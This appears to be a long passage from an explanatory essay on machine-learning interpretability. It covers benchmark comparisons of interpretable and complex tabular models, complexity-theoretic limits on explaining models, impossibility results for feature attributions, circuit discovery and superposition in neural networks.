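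The settings also affect these results. Koike tuned none of the rival models, leaving the linear model, the tree and XGBoost at their default settings. By default, the usual tree programs keep splitting until the tree fits the training cases almost exactly, which probably explains the tree's poor score on diabetes. Limiting its depth would have made the test fairer. XGBoost might also have improved with tuning, so its lead on bicycles may be larger than the table shows. For the paper's own model, by contrast, Koike did ten training runs from different starting points in each round of the test and kept the one with the lowest training error.

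Even so, the difference between the two tasks is too large to have come from the settings. On the bicycle data, the linear model's error was more than three times XGBoost's. On a third dataset of Californian house prices, the additive model with pairs had a slightly lower error than either XGBoost or the neural network, but its lead over the closer of the two was well within the variation between test rounds.

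### Larger collections of datasets

Individual examples can't show which pattern is more common. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model, which took 68,500 runs in all, so their comparison is less open to the complaint about tuning. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This means that a more readable model isn't always less accurate, though it may be on some datasets.

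*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work from more than 15 years earlier in which Hand found that simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on a well-known public collection of datasets. The paper recommends starting with a linear model or a small tree, then trying an additive model, and using something more complex only if the measured gain justifies it.

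Some researchers set a much stricter limit on what counts as simple. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study of nearly 100 datasets and argues that people can follow a model of up to about seven rules or nodes. According to the article, such a model could replace a complex one "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of the datasets. This is true only if small losses are ignored, because the best complex model in the study scored higher than the best small one on 69% of the datasets, usually by a little and in a few cases by a great deal.

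*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) shows the same pattern of many small gaps and a few very large ones. It scores models by macro F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that answer that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores so that rare answers count as much as common ones. On a dataset of 1,000 credit records, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On a dataset of 581,012 plots of land, where the task is to name the type of forest, logistic regression scored 0.476 and XGBoost 0.942.

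XGBoost beat logistic regression by an average of 0.25 across the seven datasets, but no single gap was close to that average: three were below 0.04, one was 0.15, and three were above 0.4. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the gap on an eighth dataset.

Much of that average gap comes from using a linear model to represent all simple models. Elhadri and colleagues also ran single decision trees. On a dataset about cars, logistic regression scored 0.358, a single tree 0.932 and XGBoost 0.974. Taking the better of the two simple models on each dataset reduces the average gap to XGBoost from 0.25 to 0.06. This slightly overstates the simple models' performance, because the better one is chosen after the scores are known. A tree that does well on half a million plots of land may also be far too large for anyone to read. Still, the results show that a linear model can fail badly on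 data where a tree of yes-or-no questions works well.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested this point on a much larger scale. It compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, nine on 137 tasks with a numerical outcome and seven on 79 tasks with a yes-or-no outcome. On the numerical tasks there was a clear order, with EBM and symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula that fits the data) at the top and the linear models near the bottom. On the yes-or-no tasks EBM had a slight advantage, but the results of most methods overlapped too much to give a stable order. Properties of a dataset, such as its size or how well a straight line fitted it, helped predict which method would do best on the numerical tasks but not on the yes-or-no tasks.

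The study shows that the choice among interpretable models can matter a good deal. It included no black-box models, so it can't show what an organisation gives up by choosing an interpretable one. A company that replaces a linear model with a neural network and sees a large improvement has learned that the linear model was inadequate, but an additive model or a short formula might have brought most of that improvement.

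### Images and text

All of these comparisons use tables, in which each column already means something. On photographs, the more complex models did better. Until about 2012, most programs for recognising objects ran a fairly simple classifier on hand-designed features such as the edge statistics described earlier. In that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, a neural network that learned its own features won by a wide margin. Researchers in the field largely abandoned hand-designed features over the next few years. Elhadri and colleagues note that on tables, by contrast, ordinary neural networks continued to do worse than tree ensembles.

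Large neural networks also dominate work with text, but their advantage depends on the task. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) compares models that predict star ratings from the wording of Amazon reviews. The data covered four product categories, each with 10,000 reviews spread evenly over the five ratings, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A logistic regression used one feature per word, with a higher value the more often the word appeared in the review and a lower value the more common it was across all reviews. It predicted the rating correctly for 48% to 54% of reviews, depending on the category. BERT, a language model with about 184 million parameters, was right for 54% to 56%. Its lead was nearly six points for phones and two points for office products.

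A model based on separate words ignores their order. "Disappointed at first, impressed later" and "impressed at first, disappointed later" contain the same words, so the logistic regression must give them the same rating. BERT processes each word in its context, so it can rate them differently.

BERT had another advantage because its developers had already trained it on other text and then on product reviews, while the other models learned only from the reviews in the experiment. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of complexity. Atrey and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same word features as the logistic regression. It was about one point more accurate than the regression in three of the four categories and almost two points less accurate in the other. Extra complexity therefore added very little without word order or earlier training.

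All the models scored low, which suggests that the task is noisy. Two customers can write much the same review but give different ratings, one three stars and the other four, and the models mostly confused neighbouring ratings. Star ratings are therefore an exception to Rudin's classification of language problems as noiseless. A simple model is likely to perform more like a complex one on a task like this than on translation or question answering, where the text contains most of the information needed.

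### Tabular foundation models

For years, tree ensembles were the leading models for tabular data. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* dates the change to 2025, when the second version of TabPFN, a neural network, outperformed carefully tuned ensembles on tables of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model. Its developers train it once on a vast number of artificial tables, and users apply it to their own data without retraining it. A user gives the network past cases with known outcomes, along with some new cases, and it predicts the outcomes of the new ones.

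Additive models roughly matched complex ones in earlier comparisons, but those comparisons were largely with tree ensembles and ordinary neural networks, so the finding needed rechecking. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) provide data for this in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, where they ran many kinds of model on four collections of datasets with yes-or-no or multiple-choice outcomes. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions for four of the models. TabICLv2 is a foundation model similar to TabPFN, and CatBoost is a tree ensemble.

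| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM (additive) | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

CatBoost and EBM are almost level on three of the collections, which agrees with the older studies. TabICLv2 is ahead of both on every collection. With every dataset weighted equally, CatBoost leads EBM by an average of 1.1 percentage points and TabICLv2 leads EBM by 3.5. The new models have widened the gap, so an organisation that chose an additive model because tree ensembles were hardly any better now gives up more accuracy than it did then.

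The gap also exists for numerical outcomes. On 119 datasets with such outcomes, Eisenberg and colleagues divided each model's typical error by the typical spread of the outcome, so always predicting the average would score about 1. TabICLv2 scored 0.48, CatBoost 0.54, EBM 0.60 and a linear model 0.70.

These tests favour foundation models in one respect, because Eisenberg and colleagues used no more than 1,600 training rows from any dataset. An additive model has to learn every curve from those rows, while a foundation model also uses patterns learned in its earlier training, as BERT did with the reviews. The gap might shrink if the additive model had 100,000 rows to learn from. But developers keep releasing better foundation models. AIMultiple, a commercial analyst, has already tested TabPFN-3.5, a later version than the one Eisenberg and colleagues used. Running it through AIMultiple's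 entire benchmark cost an estimated $0.68 in computing, so cost is unlikely to deter many users.

Foundation models can also help people build better simple models. As with the staircase light, a weighted sum can be enough once somebody knows which features to combine. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use TabPFN to find those combinations. Their program gives TabPFN the dataset, then hides different sets of features in each case and records how the prediction changes. This shows which features TabPFN uses in combination. The combinations found in the most cases become extra terms in an additive model, and the user can then discard TabPFN.

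Jia and colleagues ranked six models on small datasets with numerical outcomes, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 features. TabPFN had the best average rank, 1.63. EBM with four combinations chosen in this way came second with 2.26, ahead of XGBoost with 3.30 and linear regression with 4.33. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, since a narrow loss counts the same as a large one. But the order suggests that, on small tables at least, a complex model can be more useful for finding a good simple model than for replacing it.

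### Models that are interpretable in name only

Koike disputes an assumption behind the comparisons so far, that a person can read an additive model. He argues that in practice, programs such as EBM produce curves and grids so irregular, with sharp local jumps, that a practitioner can't interpret them or check them against what is known about the subject.

The number of plots is also a problem. In Koike's tests, EBM could use up to five times as many feature pairs as features. For the bicycle data, that allows 65 shaded grids and 13 curves, or 78 plots. For the diabetes data, it allows 105 grids and 21 curves, and the grids raised the AUC only from 0.829 to 0.831. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* notes that a reader of the bicycle model had to combine one curve with seven grids to see how the hour affects rentals.

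In Koike's alternative, BAM, every term must be a smooth hill or valley over two features, which the program chooses during training. He illustrates it with passengers on the *Titanic*, using three terms. One raises the score of women in first class, another lowers the score of adults in third class, and the last further raises the score of women travelling without a spouse or siblings. For one passenger, who died, the three terms come to 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. With a constant of −0.010, the total is about −1.92, which translates into a 13% chance of survival. A reader can see that almost the whole prediction comes from the term for age and class, and can compare that term with what historians know about the evacuation.

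BAM's simplicity makes it less accurate on some tasks. With 15 hills and valleys, its error on bicycles was 66.0, compared with 49.4 for EBM with pairs. On diabetes its AUC was 0.824 instead of 0.831, which hardly matters. The accuracy that people credit to "interpretable models" may therefore belong to versions that few people could interpret. Koike supports his claim that BAM is easier to grasp by showing the plots side by side, but he did not test the claim on readers.

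The bicycle data also suggest a way to keep the plots simple while losing less accuracy. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* replaces the grids with separate curves, such as one for the hour on working days and another for the hour on days off. These curves recovered 83% of the accuracy that a plain additive model loses compared with one that includes pairs of features. In a small trial, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from these curves than from grids.

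Smooth curves can also mislead. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, warns that additive models are often not identifiable, meaning that different sets of curves can give the same predictions. If weight and waist size rise and fall together almost perfectly in a medical dataset, one fitted model may attribute a patient's risk to weight and another to waist size, with practically the same predictions. Breiman had raised the same worry about fitted formulas. John urges restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

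The problem is greater when a model's simple final step depends on a complicated one. Atrey and colleagues added BERT's prediction as a feature in their logistic regression, and accuracy rose to between 54% and 59%. The result is still a weighted sum, so anyone can read the weight on BERT's prediction, but that weight doesn't show how BERT produced the prediction.

Elhadri and colleagues present their own model, XNNTAB, as fully interpretable, although it has a similar structure. A neural network computes hidden features, and the prediction is their weighted sum. To give each hidden feature a meaning, a separate program looks for a short rule that describes the cases in which the feature is most active. The match is often loose. In a dataset on incomes, the rule for one feature was "female, aged 18 or under, working 24 hours a week or less", but it covered only 24% of the cases that strongly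 activated the feature. Another rule covered 82%. On the forest data, a reader would also have to go through an average of 115 features to follow one prediction.

Eisenberg and colleagues built a model of this kind from a foundation model. Their model starts with one set of weights for the whole dataset. For each new case, it uses the foundation model to find the 400 most similar past cases, fits a second set of weights to the first set's errors on those cases, and adds the two sets together. It scored only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points below TabICLv2 on the four collections, and did better than EBM on all of them.

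The contributions of the features add up exactly to the score for each case, but they don't show why the model picked those 400 neighbours. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that a feature with a weight of zero may still have influenced the prediction. A bank using such a model could truthfully tell an applicant that her postcode had a weight of zero, even if the postcode had determined which past borrowers the model compared her with. A faster version of the model gave every feature a weight of zero, and so offered no explanation, for 44% of the real cases on which Eisenberg and colleagues tested its explanations.

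### How far the results carry over to a particular use

The result depends on which datasets researchers choose. The developers of TabArena, a widely used benchmark, selected 51 datasets from a pool of 1,053, according to Codesota. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* left out artificial datasets because many come from exact physical equations and would favour methods that search for formulas. Such choices are often sensible, but including more datasets like the diabetes survey, or more like the bicycle rentals, would change the average gap.

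Many comparisons also appear in papers that introduce a new model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* warns that this can bias the results in the new model's favour, even unintentionally. Koike, Elhadri and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, and Eisenberg and colleagues all presented their own methods. The bias should affect their comparisons of other people's models less, since they had no obvious reason to favour either EBM or CatBoost. Kruschel and colleagues set out to compare existing models, so their study is a useful check.

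Because a benchmark dataset is fixed, it also doesn't show how a simple model can help people correct the data. Rudin's team corrected the manhole records once engineers could follow the model, but in a benchmark every model gets the same data, errors included. The fixed table also makes a benefit of complex models harder to see. Someone has already decided which columns to record, so learned features add less than they would with raw sensor readings or free text.

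Random splits are a further weakness. Suppose the test set for the bicycle data is a random fifth of the hours. For most of the test hours, the training data will include the hour before and the hour after. A rental company predicting next summer's demand won't have data from neighbouring hours. If habits or prices change in the meantime, the detailed patterns that gave XGBoost its lead may also be out of date. Training on the first year and testing on the second would be closer to what the company needs.

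*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* did test its models under changed conditions. For yes-or-no outcomes, it altered the share of positive cases in the test set by up to a factor of two. For numerical outcomes, it left a quarter of the range, such as the highest values, out of training and tested the models on that quarter. These tests are hard, but they change how often each outcome occurs, not how the features relate to the outcome. A change in that relationship decided between the linear and the flexible model in the example of the two hospitals.

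Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 400 cases in a single test. On 400 cases, a model that is right 85% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere between 81% and 89% by luck. A lead of one or two points on one dataset of that size is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, although the same lead averaged over a hundred datasets is harder to dismiss. A bank with millions of past loans can measure the difference between models on its own data much more precisely than any of these studies.

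Once the bank is sure of the gap in accuracy, it still has to decide whether the gap matters. One percentage point on 100,000 applications is 1,000 more wrong decisions. The bank may accept that loss for a model its staff can check if the model only sorts applications for a human reviewer who corrects most mistakes, but perhaps not if each wrong decision means a family loses its home. Two models with the same accuracy can also make mistakes about different people, so the choice between them can still cause harm.

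## Mathematical results on how hard models are to explain

A bank's staff will have to answer questions about its model's decisions, whichever model it chooses. A computer can work out an exact answer almost at once for some kinds of model, but the same question could take longer than anyone can wait for others.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed choosing a precise question about a model's output and asking how fast the work needed for an exact answer grows with the size of the model. If it grows slowly for one kind of model and very fast for another, they count the first as more interpretable for that question. They don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, since most other definitions refer to human understanding and theirs does not.

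### Smallest sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for a model's output is a set of features whose values guarantee that output, whatever values the other features take. A smallest sufficient reason has the fewest features possible.

Suppose a bank uses a linear model with four yes-or-no features, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the bank approves any score of at least 6. An applicant who answers yes to all four scores 11 and is approved. Her first two answers are enough to guarantee this, because they add up to 8 even if the other two change to no. No single answer is enough, since the largest weight is 5. The first two answers are therefore the smallest sufficient reason for the approval, and a computer can find them by sorting the weights and adding them from the largest down until the total reaches 6.

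Barceló and colleagues also studied the smallest change that would alter the output. If any one of the applicant's answers changed to no, she would still score at least 6 and be approved. If the first two both changed, she would score 3 and the bank would refuse her, so the smallest change involves two features. They also studied how many ways of filling in the remaining features lead to a yes once some are fixed. If only the first answer is fixed, the other three have eight possible combinations, and the bank approves seven.

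Computer scientists compare kinds of model by sorting problems into classes. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as a person can check a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time method exists for any such problem. For problems in coNP, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. For problems in Σ₂ᵖ, even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as anything in coNP. #P contains problems of counting solutions, which researchers believe are harder still.

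Barceló and colleagues proved the following results for models with yes-or-no features. A problem is "complete" for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin.

| Question about one output | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
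| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other features give a yes? | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

Neural networks are the hardest to explain, or tied for hardest, on every question. Which of the other two is harder depends on the question. Counting is hard for a linear model only when the weights have many digits, and Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can always approximate the count quickly for a linear model, but not for a neural network.

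Networks are hard to explain because they can contain any logical formula. A ReLU unit that computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it acts as "and". One that computes 1 − x turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, so it acts as "not". Such units can be connected into a network that outputs 1 exactly when a given set of conditions holds. Deciding whether any change to the input would make the network output 1 then means deciding whether the conditions can all hold at once, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. Under a further assumption, and with limits on the precision of the weights, Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest such change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

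A smallest sufficient reason for a particular output can also be long, even when the model uses a simple rule that a person could follow. For the light that depends on 41 switches, every sufficient reason must include all 41, because flipping any one changes the output.

### Combining simple models

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied how the difficulty of explaining an ensemble depends on the number, size and type of the models in it. They proved that finding the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction takes polynomial time for one tree or one linear model, but is NP-complete for an ensemble of either. The problem remains hard even when every model in the ensemble is very small.

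An ensemble of just two linear models is enough to make exact explanation intractable. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether any selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly a given target. One linear model can test whether the total is at least the target, and another can test whether it is at most the target. If the ensemble outputs yes only when both models do, it outputs yes only for selections that add up to the target. A method that could always determine whether some change to the input would turn a no into a yes could therefore solve subset sum, which is NP-complete. With five linear models, finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard as it is for a neural network.

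This result is less of a concern for models with small whole-number weights, because subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. With small weights, a computer can list every pair of totals the two models can reach and answer quickly. The difficulty also comes from the voting. If a bank instead averages the scores of two linear models before applying a threshold, it gets another linear model.

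Ensembles of a few trees are easier to explain. Each case ends at one leaf of every tree, so with only a few trees a computer can check every combination of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, but 100 such trees have 10²⁰⁰. For any fixed number of trees, Bassan and colleagues found polynomial-time methods for most of the questions they studied, though not for the smallest sufficient reason. They suggest that people who want explanations should prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones, though a person trying to read the trees might well prefer many shallow ones.

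### Readable models that are hard to explain

Even a single decision tree can be hard to explain if the explanation must be as short as possible. The answers along a case's path from the top of the tree to a leaf are easy to trace, and they form a sufficient reason, meaning that they guarantee the output. But some of them may be unnecessary because other branches lead to the same output, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard.

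*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that the task becomes much easier if a sufficient reason only has to be subset-minimal, rather than the smallest possible. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if none of its features can be left out, even if a different, smaller reason exists. In the loan example, the last three answers guarantee a score of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and all three are needed, so they form a subset-minimal reason, although the smallest reason has only two features. A computer can find a subset-minimal reason by starting with all the features and dropping each one in turn if the rest still guarantee the output. For a decision tree, this takes polynomial time.

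For sets of if-then rules, even this weaker goal is hard. Suppose a hospital's rule set flags a patient as high-risk if any one of several rules applies. The conditions of a rule that applies guarantee the flag, and a doctor can read them off the page. That reason would be good enough for most purposes, even if it is slightly longer than necessary. Showing that a shorter list of conditions would also guarantee the flag is harder, because a computer would have to show that at least one rule applies to every patient who meets those conditions, whatever their other features. Ordyniak and colleagues proved that finding a subset-minimal reason is coNP-hard even if every rule is short.

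The difficulty of explaining an additive model depends on how its curves are made and what values its features can take. To check whether an applicant's age and income guarantee approval, a computer must find the lowest point of every other feature's curve, which shows how far the score could fall. If each feature has a short list of possible values, the computer can check them one by one. If a feature can take any value in a range, the computer can still find the lowest point quickly for splines, the smooth curves statisticians traditionally use. But a neural network can produce a curve with so many bends that finding its lowest point is hard. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) proved in *Additive Models Explained* that finding the smallest change that would alter a decision takes polynomial time for models with splines but is NP-complete for models with curves made from neural networks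 or boosted trees. Rounding features to a few fixed values, such as age in whole years, makes the problem easy again.

These results let the remaining features take any combination of values, including impossible ones. Ruling out an explanation because an applicant "could still be refused if she were 12 years old with 20 years of employment" tells her nothing useful. One remedy is to use a second model to recognise unrealistic cases so that they can be ignored. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proved that finding an explanation then becomes at least as hard as explaining the second model. In the paper's example, a decision tree distinguishes pictures of 0 from pictures of 1. Recognising every other kind of picture may take a neural network, and finding an explanation that ignores those pictures is NP-hard even though the tree is simple.

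### Finding circuits inside networks

Another way to explain a network is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour on some task by itself. Researchers have found circuits in trained networks, but finding the smallest one is computationally hard. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) studied the problem for general networks of neurons. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that the search for circuits stays intractable even without other practical obstacles, and that no efficient method can guarantee a good approximation.

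The amount of work depends on what counts as minimal. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has two yes-or-no inputs and six components. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of components do. Call the components A to F:

- A copies the second input.
- B and C each copy the first input.
- D and E each output 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.
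- F always outputs 0.

B and C cancel each other out, as do D and E, so the network's output always equals the second input. A alone reproduces this output and is the smallest circuit. A, B and C together also reproduce it. Removing any one of these three breaks the circuit, but removing B and C together does not. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop at three components when one is enough.

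Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, introduced a much weaker goal, which is to find a circuit with at least one necessary component. Components A to E meet this standard, though four of the five are unnecessary. A computer can find such a circuit in a network of a million components with about 20 checks. Ensuring that every component is individually necessary can take a number of checks that grows with the square of the network's size, about a trillion for a million components, and each check can be slow.

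B and D also form a circuit, because combining the first input with D's output recovers the second input. That circuit performs a different calculation from A, but both match the network on every input. Even an exact search can therefore leave a researcher with more than one explanation of how the network works.

Faster methods do not guarantee finding the smallest circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the connections between parts of a language model using computation that grows with roughly the square of the number of locations examined.

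### Explanations simpler than the model

Another argument concerns whether an accurate short explanation exists at all, regardless of how long someone searches. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function.

If an explanation gives the same output as the model on every input, its program also computes the model, so that program can't be shorter than the model's shortest program. Any explanation with a shorter program must therefore differ from the model on at least one input.

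An explanation that is wrong on a single input satisfies the theorem, but that error may not matter. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible inputs, and the one where the explanation is wrong might be a combination of features that no real person could have.

Rao also argues that explanations can be badly wrong for a random function, one whose answer to each input comes from a coin toss. He goes too far in stating that any program even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. A program that stored 80% of the table and gave the more common of the two answers for the rest would be wrong on at most 10% of the inputs. The claim does hold for much shorter programs, but a trained model that predicts well has found some regularity in its data, so its outputs are unlikely to resemble coin tosses.

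Program length is also a poor measure of human understanding. A telephone directory needs a long program even though anyone can use it, while a short encryption routine can produce output in which nobody can see a pattern. The length of the shortest program has little to do with the number of weights in a network. If a network with a million weights has learned the rule for the 41 switches perfectly, a short program computes the same function, so the theorem allows a short explanation with no errors.

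An explanation doesn't have to imitate the whole model. For example, the statement that an applicant's first two answers guarantee approval is simpler than the model and always true. Rao's theorem doesn't apply to it because it makes no claim about applicants with different answers. Rao also shows that explanations for a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model. He concludes that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error all at once. That would be a serious problem for a law that required a short replacement for the whole model, but a much smaller one for a law that required true reasons for individual decisions.

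### What feature attributions leave open

Many explanation tools produce feature attributions, which give each feature a share of the credit for an output. SHAP, one of the most widely used, considers every order in which the features could be revealed and averages how much each one changes the expected output. These values are simple to calculate for an additive model that predicts a number from features that vary independently. If the curve for age has a height of 2 at the applicant's age and an average height of 0.5, age receives 1.5. But Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz proved that calculating exact SHAP values is #P-complete once a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. A bank could therefore calculate exact SHAP values for a score much more easily than for the decision based on it.

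Even exact values may not answer an applicant's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the case in question and its average output for a reference group, such as the training data. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature's credit depends only on that feature's curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case in question.

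Suppose two models score applicants on income alone, and both give a score of 0.6 to an applicant who earns £40,000. Around that income, one model's score rises with income and the other's falls. Both models average 0.5 over the reference group. Any complete method must then give her income a credit of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 under both models, although earning slightly more would raise her score under one and lower it under the other.

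Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist very generally. Choose any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising and falling. Someone who sees only the attribution has to guess which of the two the model does. Let sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities of guessing correctly for each kind of behaviour, in the worst case over all models that behave that way. Then

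sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes its behaviour further away, which can give the credit any desired value.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the reference group must include values outside the range of small changes in question, which is usually true. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that combine the chosen behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere.

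The guarantee concerns the worst model in the class, and attributions might work better on a real model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore considered simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve. Under their assumptions about the reference group, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for at least a quarter of the curves but fewer than half. They also found failures in trained networks.

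*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that a simple list of credits unsurprisingly fails to capture a very complicated model. It proves that attribution also fails for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that giving credit to groups of features can succeed. The objection is slightly off, because the earlier theorem's counterexamples need only a few straight-line pieces. Together, the two results suggest that the main problem is giving each feature a single number, which leaves out too much.

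If the applicant wants to know whether earning more would help, a simple alternative is for the bank to score 20 copies of her application with slightly different incomes and compare the results. For very small changes, the slope of the model's score at her current income is enough. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out.

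### Getting answers in practice

The complexity results all describe how the work grows in the worst case. Many models in use are small enough for a computer to check every possibility. For example, a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason for one person by going through every set of features and, for each set, every combination of values for the remaining features. With 21 yes-or-no features, as many as in the diabetes survey, this takes 3²¹, or about 10.5 billion, runs of the model, which is feasible if each run is fast. With 100 features, it would take about 5 × 10⁴⁷ runs.

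Finding a change that would have altered the decision is much easier, provided that a small one exists. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that the search is feasible for any model that a computer can run quickly. With 100 yes-or-no features, trying every change to one, two or three of them takes 166,750 runs, even if the model is a huge neural network. A bank that doesn't know how its model works can therefore often still tell an applicant what would have led to approval. A sufficient reason is harder to establish because it has to hold for every combination of the other features, and testing a million combinations without finding an exception doesn't prove that there are none.

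Finding a nearly smallest reason is also hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, proved that for a network with n features, guaranteeing a reason within a factor of slightly less than √n of the smallest is intractable. For 10,000 features, that factor is roughly 100. Methods without such a guarantee may still do well on ordinary cases, and Bassan and colleagues developed one. They trained networks to output a set of features with each prediction, penalizing sets that were too large or that failed to preserve the prediction when the other features changed. On images and text, these networks produced short reasons faster than methods applied after training, with similar accuracy. But training only searches for changes to the other features that alter the prediction, and it can miss some, so a reason can still be wrong.

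Specialised solvers can sometimes prove that a circuit closely matches the full network. Hadad and colleagues used one to test circuits in vision networks that are common in verification research. They joined a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both received the same image. The solver then searched for any image within a small distance of a chosen one on which the two outputs differed by more than a set amount. Proving that no such image exists shows that the circuit matches the network to within that amount on all of the infinitely many images in that range. Hadad and colleagues obtained such proofs for their circuits. When an ordinary method found circuits by testing samples, tiny changes to the image were enough to stop them matching the network. The proofs cover only images close to the chosen ones, so a circuit could still fail to match the network on a new photograph.

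## Experiments that look inside trained networks

A developer can read every weight in a neural network, run the network on any input and record what each unit does. Neuroscientists have no such access to a brain. But this access doesn't by itself explain the network's behavior. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us".

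Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover a readable procedure from a network's weights. The weights in the middle of a network connect units, or neurons, that have no labels. Researchers can try to work out what a neuron detects by collecting the inputs that activate it most. Some neurons in image networks detect one thing, such as curves, but this seems to be rare in language models, where a neuron often responds to several unrelated things and one learned feature may involve many neurons. Even a neuron with a clear meaning usually affects the output through later layers, where other neurons can amplify or cancel its effect.

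### Superposition

The leading explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, in which a network stores more learned features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training small networks to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two neurons and then reconstruct all five. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five.

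The network fitted five features into two dimensions by giving each one a direction in a plane, 72 degrees from the next, like the corners of a regular pentagon. It reads a feature by measuring how far the current point lies along that feature's direction. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others.

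Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1. It reads as 1, but its two neighbours read as 0.31 and the other two as −0.81, when all four should read as 0. A ReLU unit turns the negative readings into zero. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU, the neighbours also read as 0, but feature 1 drops to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms, with the network shrinking the true values as it suppresses small interference.

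The method fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a strength of 1, their arrows partly cancel, leaving an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly in the direction of feature 2. After the subtraction, feature 2 reads as 0.31 although it is absent, and features 1 and 3, which are present, read as zero.

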